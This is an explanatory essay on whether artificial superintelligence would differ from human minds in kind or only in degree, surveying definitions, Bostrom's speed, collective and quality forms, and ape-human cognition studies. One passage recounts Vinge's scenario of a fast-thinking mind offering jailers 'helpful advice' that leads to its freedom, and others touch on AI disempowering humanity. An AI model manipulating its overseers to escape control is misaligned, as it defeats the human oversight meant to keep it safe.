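# Would artificial superintelligence differ from human intelligence in kind or only in degree?

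## What does "superintelligence" mean, and how does it differ from human-level AI?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds humans across virtually all mental tasks, including research, planning, writing, persuasion and machine design. No such system exists yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), one step below it, is AI that performs at about the level of a single human across most mental tasks. Several leading AI companies have made superintelligence their stated goal, while campaigners and some lawmakers want to ban it, so the word now appears in petitions, bills and company names as well as in research papers.

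Writers disagree about what a superintelligent system would be like. Some expect it to think as people do, only faster, in more copies and with a better memory. Others expect it to think in ways that people could not follow, much as an ape cannot follow physics. Weighing these views requires knowing what "superintelligence" means, and definitions differ widely in how capable a system must be to qualify.

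### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would also surpass people at that. It could then build a machine better than itself, which could build a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*).

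Good was much less definite about how such machines would think. He thought the first one would most likely contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that people would probably build it in their own image. Earlier machines would make the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "superintelligence" its usual meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, and he counted social skills and wisdom among these areas as well as creativity in science. His definition leaves open whether a superintelligence is conscious and whether it runs on one computer, a network of them or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but in Bostrom's view they are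 not intellects, and they do much worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect whose mental performance is far above that of humans in nearly every field that matters, and distinguishes faster, larger and better-thinking forms of it. This definition replaces the best human brains with "humans" as the standard of comparison, which leaves unclear whether the machine must outperform each person individually or people working together. Later authors have answered this differently, and the two answers set very different thresholds.

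### How good, and at how much?

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser uses pocket calculators to distinguish a system's level of performance from its generality, meaning the range of things it can do. People often confuse the two. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else, and nobody considers them superintelligent. The first large language models (the technology behind chatbots) could attempt nearly anything but did most of it poorly.

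"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies AI systems in a grid by performance and generality. The grid has five levels of performance above a zero level for software without AI, and each of the five has a narrow and a general version.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | Name of the general system |
|---|---|---|---|
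| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, the voice assistant | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the grammar checker | Expert AGI |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the chess computer | Exceptional AGI |
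| 5, Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, so "Competent" requires more than the average person's ability. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most mental tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some of them.

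Superintelligence in the sense of Good, Bostrom or Morris and colleagues requires excellence across many fields, and AlphaFold shows why excellence in one is not enough. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists can, and it is rated at the top level for that task alone. People still choose which proteins matter, plan the experiments, raise the money, write up the results and decide how to use the predictions. Good's argument also fails for such a system, because surpassing everyone at predicting protein structures gives a machine no particular ability to design machines.

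Morris and colleagues did not specify what share of tasks an AI must be able to do to count as general. They expected it to be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They also left undecided whether the humans in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, which can greatly change the standard an AI has to meet.

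### A bar the size of a research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper that shares two authors with "Levels of AGI", defines an AGI as a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. An ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Genewein and colleagues treat the two as regions on a continuum and see no need for a sharp threshold. As a theoretical measure of that continuum, they borrow the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average success over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more.

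To illustrate the distance, though, they describe a contest between a machine and tens of thousands of well-coordinated people of expert ability. The people work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated culture (textbooks, education and so on) of 2010. The machine must reliably do better than the group in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

At the lowest reading of "tens of thousands", 10,000 experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years of effort. If a career lasts forty years, that equals the entire careers of 2,500 experts. With 50,000 experts, the total is 500,000 person-years. The machine has about one year, so even at the lower figure it would have to match the work of 100,000 experts working in parallel for that year. Real projects do not divide so neatly, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Genewein and colleagues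 compare the human team to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

Limiting the human team to 2010 technology keeps the standard fixed. People can do more with better tools, so the standard would otherwise rise as technology improved. The limit also rules out a team that spends its first years building an ASI and then hands the problem over to it.

Genewein and colleagues explain in a footnote that the "collective" they compare a machine with is whatever arrangement of people would do best, whether a team of the ideal size or one gifted individual. Committees do some things badly, as Bostrom's remark about conversation suggests, so a machine could otherwise look superhuman merely because it was compared with a crowd.

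By contrast, the top level in the grid only requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues would therefore call a system ASI if it were slightly better than the best living person at every mental task. But a large aerospace company might still comfortably beat that system working alone at designing an airliner, since no single person could design one either. The system would fall short of Genewein and colleagues' standard. They allow that a machine at expert level in every area, but not above it, would arguably be superintelligent in some sense, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI.

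They also considered defining ASI as a system whose results no longer improve when a large group of humans is added to it. They set this definition aside, partly because it could set a much higher bar. If people can use AI to amplify their own abilities, they might keep contributing something long after the AI alone had outperformed any research field.

None of these standards can be tested in full. It isn't practical to isolate 10,000 experts for a decade with old computers, and Genewein and colleagues themselves list measuring general ability above the human level as an unsolved problem. In practice, people will judge claims of superintelligence by performance on a list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims about AGI, points out that a high score shows breadth only across the tasks on the list, and that the party making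 the claim chooses the list. That party can also add or remove tasks afterwards. The same caution applies more strongly to ASI, because there are no human scores at the top of the scale for comparison.

### The word in public life

The best-known public definition comes from a campaign document, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. It described the goal of many AI companies as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It called for a prohibition on developing them until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that this will be done safely and controllably. The institute, a non-profit, lists more than 134,000 signatures. The definition is close to the top level of the grid, but adds "significantly" and doesn't mention teams.

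American lawmakers have set the threshold far lower. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence outright. Their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* says the ban covers systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that matches humans would be AGI, and "a broad range" is arguably less than "most", so the ban might begin somewhat before AGI. It also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The text published by the U.S. Congress of an earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, contains this clause too.

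A second part of the Sanders and Casar definition covers any AI system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability. A fairly narrow system could in principle qualify if it were good enough at the relevant tasks. The first part includes systems that match human cognitive ability, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, a report for the Associated Press, mentioned only a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

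Company leaders define these thresholds differently. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, defines AGI as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. His definition of AGI is more demanding than DeepMind's median-human standard. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". That is well above AGI as defined here but still below ASI in DeepMind's sense, because outdoing one laureate in each field is easier than outdoing the whole field.

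Some people use "superintelligence" so loosely that it implies hardly any particular level of ability. Meta named a division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and a start-up called Safe Superintelligence reached a valuation of $30 billion that year without a product. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would start calling artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*. Used that way, the term covers all AI, including grammar checkers. People have also come to use "AGI" for a higher level of ability than before. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean what he would call ASI.

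### Where AI stands in December 2026

Today's best AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. According to Genewein and colleagues, AI has proved that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. It has also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI said in September that AGI may have arrived, or be imminent, with its model Astra. If that is right, the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill may already cover a product in use. Musser reports that others disagree with OpenAI. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, says Astra is faster than he is but does nothing he could not do on his own, and he thinks it lacks a creative spark. No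 system is an ASI by DeepMind's standard.

### Performance and the thinking behind it

Goertzel's complaint is about how a system thinks, which the definitions above mostly leave out. Morris and colleagues made it a principle to define AGI by "capabilities, not processes", so a system can qualify without thinking or understanding as people do. There are good reasons for this principle. We can measure what a system does, but there is no agreed way to measure how closely its thinking resembles ours, and for many practical purposes the results are what matter.

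But it means that very different machines could meet the same definition. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, gives as a bare minimum a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, well coordinated and running at a hundred times human speed. Even 1,000 machines running at that speed with only the ability of an ordinary expert would do 100,000 expert-years of work in one year, which is the effort in DeepMind's contest at its lowest reading. If they coordinated well enough, they might win using only thoughts that a human expert could have had. A different machine might win with concepts that no human could form, and both would be ASI.

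Morris and colleagues come closest to describing a difference in kind when they suggest that an ASI might perform tasks that "qualitatively differ from existing human skills". Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from large amounts of data, and communicating with animals by analysing their calls, brain waves and body language. People cannot do these things unaided. Yet each example, as they describe it, works by finding patterns in a great deal of data, which patient people with good instruments also do. Bostrom likewise calls better computational architectures and learning algorithms "qualitative" advantages of machines, possibly more important than speed or memory, and harder to predict. Neither the word "qualitative" nor these examples establish that a superintelligence would think in a different kind of way. The definitions state how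 well it must perform, and a machine could meet all of them whether its thinking differed from ours in kind or only in degree.

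## What would make a mind different in kind and not only in degree?

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which it calls speed, collective and quality. The first two would do more of what human minds already do. Quality superintelligence would think better, and much of the dispute is about what "better" means.

### Faster minds, more minds, better minds

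A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but thousands or millions of times faster. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in about 8.8 hours. Physics allows this, since transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

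But the outside world would not speed up, so a week-long laboratory experiment would feel to such a mind like about 19,000 years. Hutter (2012) explains in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that speeding up a thinker but not its surroundings gives it more time to reflect on each observation but fewer observations, so its decisions are better reasoned but less informed. Bostrom adds that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of subjective years. If its memory capacity were fixed, it would eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned.

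A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing person or organisation across many fields. Bostrom imagines "MegaEarth", a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once. Collectives do best on problems that can be split into parts for different people to solve and check separately, such as building a space shuttle. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible machine version, a "super-collective" of very many similar AI agents that continuously share what they know. Identical agents could directly share the changes that learning makes to their networks, whereas the inhabitants of MegaEarth would have to teach one another in words.

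*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, argues that a fast mind can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the task or spend time communicating. For example, someone who works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching for it will find it only a little sooner than one person would.

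Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He illustrates the idea with animals and with people who lack a single mental faculty, such as the ability to recognise tunes. He takes these cases to suggest that there may be useful faculties no human has. He also doubts that an office building full of hack writers could write a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. A quality superintelligence might solve problems whose parts are too interdependent to be worked on separately.

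These differences concern what Bostrom calls direct reach, meaning what a system can do with the abilities it has. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology needed to create the others. A fast mind or a large collective could do the research that leads to a better kind of mind. A collective could also integrate its members more tightly until they formed a single intellect. Humans have the same indirect reach if they can eventually build any superintelligence, though they would take longer. So a difference in degree could lead to a difference in kind if one mind built another, and the builder might not be able to follow what its creation thinks.

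### Vinge's dog

Two decades earlier, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had contrasted faster minds with better ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster. He thought even such a mind could be dangerous. A prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly would have a year to plan for every 32 seconds the jailers experience, and could probably devise some "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

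Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would involve more than faster thinking. He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in 8.8 hours, as the emulation would, but would presumably still think only about the things dogs think about. Vinge added that something different might happen if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. He found it hard to say what strong superhumanity would be like, but expected such minds to communicate far faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit a problem.

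The computer scientist Toby Walsh later used the example of a dog to argue against predictions of runaway machine intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) argued that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess, so faster computers will not by themselves become more intelligent. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that most intelligence tests are timed, so extra speed would raise a system's score. But speed helps only if the system can already answer the questions, and a dog would score nothing even with unlimited time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes a better objection, that brain emulation undermines Walsh's argument. An emulation starts with a human mind, which is already capable of playing chess.

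The dog example also shows that Bostrom's claim about indirect reach holds only for minds above some threshold, because neither a very fast dog nor a planet full of dogs would ever design a quality superintelligence. Whether humans are above that threshold remains open until they design one. Walsh similarly objects that singularity arguments in general assume people are clever enough to design the machine that starts the process.

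Speed and quality are also harder to separate than in the dog example. Hutter agrees that humans are more intelligent than dogs and not just faster, but he points out that many algorithms give better answers when they have more computing power. One of his thought experiments provides a rough test. If humans were already close to the upper limit of intelligence, which he thinks unlikely, they could record a society of much faster minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand it. We should be able to understand such a recording if the minds differed from ours only in speed, but strongly superhuman minds might baffle us at any playback speed.

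### Is the definition circular?

Bostrom's definition of quality superintelligence explains higher quality as being "qualitatively smarter", which is uninformative unless the reader already knows what makes one mind qualitatively smarter than another. Bostrom himself calls the concept "somewhat murky". He requires the system's intelligence to be at least as superior to ours as ours is to that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. This comparison indicates how large the difference must be, but not what it consists of.

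One possible fix is to define a difference in quality as the ability to solve vastly more complex problems. But complexity also has to be measured, usually by the number of steps or the amount of memory a solution takes. A machine that was merely fast and had a large memory would score well on those measures, so the distinction between speed and quality would disappear.

Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human expertise to ask how much better than humans an AI could become at learning, from small amounts of data, which actions best serve its goals. A mind that excelled at this would most likely be a quality superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Chimpanzees fall short of humans even with the same chances to observe and learn, because they lack the ability to make use of what they observe. On this account, experts have better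 mental representations, the structures in which the brain holds what it is thinking about. Sotala retells the case of a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house because the fire was too hot, too quiet and barely affected by water. The floor then collapsed into a burning basement he had not known was there.

This repair isn't circular, and researchers could test it by giving two minds the same evidence and comparing what they learn. But it makes quality a matter of degree. The lieutenant's representations were better than a novice's, but a novice can acquire them through practice and feedback. Better representations are a difference in kind only if the weaker mind could never acquire them.

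*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) drops the word "qualitative". It requires a superintelligence to beat groups of experts in every family of tasks by a statistically significant margin, and to keep improving itself. To calculate the margin for one family, an evaluator divides the machine's average lead over the experts by the standard error of that lead, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. A result of 2 could count as a pass. If the lead varies across 400 tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error is 10 divided by the square root of 400, or half a point, so an average lead of one point is enough. A machine could therefore pass this test with a real but small lead, and passing would not show how it thinks.

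### A definition by internal organisation

*Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields* (Chae, 2026) defines superintelligence by how a system's activity is organised, not by task scores. This is a recent version of Vinge's strong view. Chae holds that human intelligence arose from a reorganisation of primate cognition, and that superintelligence would need another such reorganisation. On this view, a system with faster verbal reasoning or more knowledge would still think in the human way.

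In Chae's model, a point in a space of N dimensions represents the whole state of a mind. One force holds the overall level of activity steady, and another keeps the state circulating. After a small disturbance, the system recovers quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Chae classes the system as superintelligent if recovery stays slow in a substantial share of directions as N grows, while the overall level of activity remains tightly controlled. Such a system is "near-critical", or close to the border between settling down and running out of control. The slow directions are meant to let a train of thought persist and rearrange itself while staying coherent.

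In simulations with up to 960 dimensions, more than 99% of the directions were slow once the system was moderately large. The set-up makes most directions slow, because the stabilising force Chae chose restrains only the overall level of activity and leaves the other directions free. Chae assumes that the equation describes minds and that slow directions improve thinking, but the simulations don't test either assumption, and the simulated system performs no tasks. Chae cites recordings in which brain activity follows a small number of collective patterns, but the recordings come from ordinary brains, so these patterns cannot mark a step beyond human thought. The criterion doesn't measure what a system can do, so a useless system could count as superintelligent and a machine that outdid every research field might not.

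Chae also argues that language compresses thought. Different internal states can produce the same sentence, so a mind might understand something it could not fully put into words. People might then be unable to follow its reasoning, but that would not mean it could do anything people cannot.

### Four meanings of "qualitative"

People who call a superintelligence qualitatively different may mean that it does tasks people cannot, that it has concepts people cannot form, that people cannot predict it, or that people cannot follow its reasoning afterwards. Each of these claims can be true while the other three are false, though they are easy to confuse.

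A program could read a telephone directory with a million entries and recite any of them a second later, which no person can do. But it uses only everyday concepts, anyone holding the directory can predict its answers, and the way it retrieves a stored entry is easy to understand.

A person blind from birth arguably cannot form a sighted person's concept of red, if part of that concept is knowing what red looks like. With a talking colour sensor, the blind person can still sort tomatoes by ripeness, predict how a sighted friend would sort them and follow the friend's reasons, because the sensor delivers the same information by another route. A machine with a sense that no human has could likewise have concepts that no human can form. If people had no other route to the same information, they probably could not do the related tasks or follow the machine's explanations either.

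Unpredictability is common between equals. Two chess players of the same strength often fail to predict each other's moves, though they can do the same things, share the same concepts and understand the moves afterwards. Unpredictability also depends on the setting. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a strong chess program's moves are unpredictable to a novice, but the novice knows the program won't reach out and knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so no machine can surprise them by playing better. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that people may be able to predict what an agent will bring about without predicting its next action, as when the novice is fairly sure of losing to the chess program.

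Reasoning can be impossible for anyone to follow even when each step is simple. For example, a program could add two small numbers through a trillion unnecessary steps of ordinary arithmetic, each depending on the one before. A child could predict the answer by doing the sum directly, but a person checking one step per second without sleep would need almost 32,000 years to finish.

Real cases often combine several of these claims, but showing that some hold does not show that the rest do. *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could not have invented it or predicted that anyone would build it, and without an explanation they would not recognise it as a solution. Yet they had the same kind of brain as people today and could have learned the physics. *Strong uncontainability* uses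 a similar comparison between the 10th and 20th centuries as a reason to expect that people could not foresee a superintelligence's strategies. The comparison supports that expectation but gives no support to the further idea that the strategies would rest on concepts people cannot form, since it shows one group far outstripping another with no difference in brains.

### Gaps in principle and gaps in practice

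Each of the four claims also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that there is a gap in principle, meaning a task or idea that humans could not manage with any amount of time, notes, tools and helpers. The weak version is that there is a gap in practice, meaning a task or idea that humans could manage in theory, but only with time or resources they will never have. "Tools" cannot include a machine that does the thinking for them, or people could close any gap by asking the superintelligence for the answer.

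The best evidence that a gap is only practical is a method that people could carry out in principle, with an estimate of how much computation it needs. For example, Hutter notes that a chess player could find the best move by searching every line of play to the end of the game. The method is easy to understand but needs far more computation than anyone can perform. That estimate applies only to the known method, and someone may find one that needs less. Showing that a practical gap will last would require a proof that every method needs too much computation, or at least a long record of failed attempts to find a shortcut.

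Evidence for a gap in principle is much harder to get. Failure alone shows little, because people who fail might have succeeded with another decade or a better teacher. A better test would be to give people steadily more time, training, notes and helpers and record how their performance changed. If it kept improving, however slowly, the gap would look practical. If it levelled off below the machine's performance under every condition, a gap in principle would become more likely, especially if some known feature of the human brain predicted where it levelled off. If the gap concerns a concept, the machine should also have seriously tried to teach it. Even many failed lessons would not prove that humans cannot form the concept, because a single later success would refute that claim.

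Bostrom's own claim is mostly about what a mind can do in practice, with finite memory and in reasonable time. He says the problems that only a quality superintelligence could solve are beyond the reach of the other forms "for all practical purposes". In an endnote, he accepts that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. But he also suggests that some problems may need new ways of representing the world that are "too deep or too complicated" for humans to discover or use effectively, and he leaves open whether more time would help. He cannot give a clear example of such a problem, and he suggests this may be partly because humans cannot even conceive of some of these tasks.

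## Does the gap between apes and humans show that such a leap is possible?

Bostrom and others use the comparison with chimpanzees as evidence that a quality superintelligence could exist, as well as to define one. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans do science, and apes cannot do it at all, however long they live and however well people teach them.
2. The human brain is only a modest modification of an ape's brain.
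3. So a modest change in a brain can open up whole fields of thought.
4. We have no reason to think the human brain is the last one for which this holds, so a further change, in a brain or in a machine, could do as much again.

Almost nobody disputes that apes lack science, but researchers disagree about what changed in our ancestors. Whether the gap shows that another leap is possible depends on what that change was, because only some kinds of change could happen again.

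### Rees, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

In *The limits of knowledge* (2012), the astronomer Martin Rees says, "A chimpanzee can't understand quantum mechanics." He argues that the chimpanzee is unaware that there is anything to understand, and that we may be in the same position about other things. Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, argued against the belief in the title and suggested that the human intellect "may hit the buffers". Earlier, Rees (2010) predicted that the beings who witness the death of the sun will differ from us as much as we differ from an insect. They might find string theory easy and be baffled by mysteries that we cannot imagine.

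In *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, Rees calls the limit a hunch and notes that the physicist David Deutsch rejects it. The chimpanzee example shows that one animal can be blind to a subject that another has mastered, but it doesn't settle whether humans are blind in the same way. Humans can list many things they do not understand, which is at least one relevant difference from chimpanzees.

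Bostrom's version builds on his examples of people who lack a single faculty, such as recognising tunes. Some autistic people likewise find social understanding very hard but do well at other kinds of thinking. General brainpower evidently isn't enough for these abilities, so they must depend on specialised circuits. Bostrom infers that a machine with circuits no human has could gain enormously from them, even with no more computing power than a brain. He suggests that we might have been just another species of ape without the circuits for complex language, and that a new set of equal value would make us superintelligent.

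Most people can recognise tunes, so we know what those who cannot are missing. We have no such comparison for an ability that everyone lacks, so the argument makes it plausible that humans lack some faculties but does not show that any of them would matter much. Bostrom's examples are built-in support for engineering, programming and business strategy, which humans have to do with "clunky general-purpose cognition". A machine with such support might be far better at all three, but people already do them, so these examples suggest a gap in practice rather than in principle.

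The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is more concerned with how far intelligence could extend beyond ours. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he writes that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer scale, with the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end and a lot of empty space beyond Einstein. He puts the two humans almost together because their brains have the same design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences are "engine tweaks". He adds that brains did not evolve to do physics, and that a human brain with trillions of synapses needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers.

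When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky treats the objection as a failure of imagination, though he admits that his own examples of minds further along the line come from science fiction. But the ape argument gives Hofstadter's objection some support, because it rests on the premise that modest changes in a brain can have enormous effects on what it can do. If so, a small difference in design between two humans could also matter a great deal, and we cannot infer from anatomy alone how close together they belong on a scale of ability.

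### Darwin's "degree" and Darwin's mistake

Darwin called the mental difference between humans and other animals "one of degree and not of kind", but he also described it as enormous. In a passage from *The Descent of Man* quoted in *why are we so odd?!* (Penn, 2011), he says the difference would remain immense even if an ape had improved as much as the dog has over the wolf.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argued that there is nonetheless a break between human and animal minds. They held that many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as which of two objects is larger or which group member dominates another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations and about roles that can't be recognised by appearance. A preschool child can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Penn and colleagues found no evidence that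 any other animal understands how "mother of" relates to "grandmother of", or forms ideas of unseen causes such as forces and beliefs.

One of their main pieces of evidence comes from a matching test. The animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and must choose BB over CD, or it sees two different objects and must choose another mismatched pair. Several species pass these tests, so they appear to grasp "same" and "different". In an experiment by Fagot and colleagues, two baboons and two people learned to match displays of sixteen icons that were either all alike or all different. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the people did almost as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same but did no better than chance when they were different.

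Penn and colleagues argue that the baboons had been judging how varied a display looked. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 4 bits for sixteen different icons, 1 bit for two different icons and 0 for any number of identical ones. A baboon that relies on variety will therefore find two different icons much harder to tell from identical ones than sixteen. Most people treat "same" as a category, so they see two different icons as just as clearly different as sixteen.

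Penn and colleagues disagree with Darwin less than their title suggests, and they call their disagreement "hedged". They describe a discontinuity in the degree to which different species can reason like a system that manipulates symbols by rules, and they accept that this discontinuity evolved largely through small steps.

Other researchers dispute even this much. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a published reply, argues that the gap looks sharp only because all our closest relatives have died out, and that it is too early to attribute it to a single trait. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals might show more relational thought if they had the experiences that lead children to it. According to the review *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, newer evidence shows that chimpanzees look towards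 the place where a person falsely believes an object to be, even when the chimpanzees know it has gone. That suggests they have at least an implicit grasp of what others think, which is more than Penn and colleagues allowed.

The reply about extinct relatives is probably right that the gap arose gradually. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a series of species, each a little more capable than the last. But a chimpanzee would be no closer to learning quantum mechanics. Many small differences in degree can add up until one mind can learn things that another can't, even in principle, so the ape argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap.

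### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have counted neurons to try to establish how modest the change in the brain was. Their figure for the human brain is about 86 billion. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* compares this with estimates of 28 billion for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla.

The human brain stands out for its total number of neurons, about three times a chimpanzee's by these counts, but they are arranged much as one would expect in a primate brain that size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain's mass fits its number of neurons, and that its share of neurons in the cerebral cortex (the folded outer layer) is not the highest among primates. The biological cause of the increase may have been small. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* reports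 that in lab-grown brain tissue, one phase of cell division takes 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 in chimpanzees, and suggests that slight changes in gene regulation could account for the larger human brain.

The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain because it comes from the brains of four men, as Goriely (2024) pointed out in *Eighty-six billion and counting*. A separate study of five elderly women gave an average of 67 billion. Taking the two studies together, he put the possible range for the average at 61 to 99 billion. If the chimpanzee figure is right, humans have 2.2 to 3.5 times as many neurons as chimpanzees, which is still a small multiple.

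A high neuron count is clearly not enough. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex had 5.6 billion, compared with perhaps 18 billion in ours if about a fifth of human neurons are there. So the number of neurons in the cortex may matter more than the total.

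Some evidence points to changes in organisation as well. The prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and working memory, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's, according to figures in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex*. Penn and colleagues also doubt that brain size alone explains the gap. They base their case partly on LISA, a computer model of analogy designed by Hummel and Holyoak. LISA has to keep track of who fills which role, for example in "John loves Mary", while keeping the role and the person distinct. This proved hard to achieve in a neural network, and required an additional system on top of the simpler one that stores memories. Penn and colleagues infer that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ability merely by enlarging a brain. This evidence is indirect because it comes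 from one model rather than from studies of brains.

If size was nevertheless the main cause, biology may have room for one more such increase. *Evolution of the human brain* estimates that brains reach their greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres and become less efficient beyond that. That is two to three times the present human volume, which is itself larger than a chimpanzee's by about the same factor. Computers don't have to fit inside a skull, so their limits are much higher.

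### Toddlers against apes

If humans simply had more general brainpower than apes, they should beat them by similar margins at every sort of mental task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this prediction in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, comparing 105 German children aged two and a half with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on 16 tasks. Ten tasks dealt with the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. The other six dealt with other minds, such as following a gaze, reading a gesture or copying a solution.

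| Average success | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward by its noise | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people. Children use these skills to learn what their group knows, and so gain most of the other abilities that distinguish human adults.

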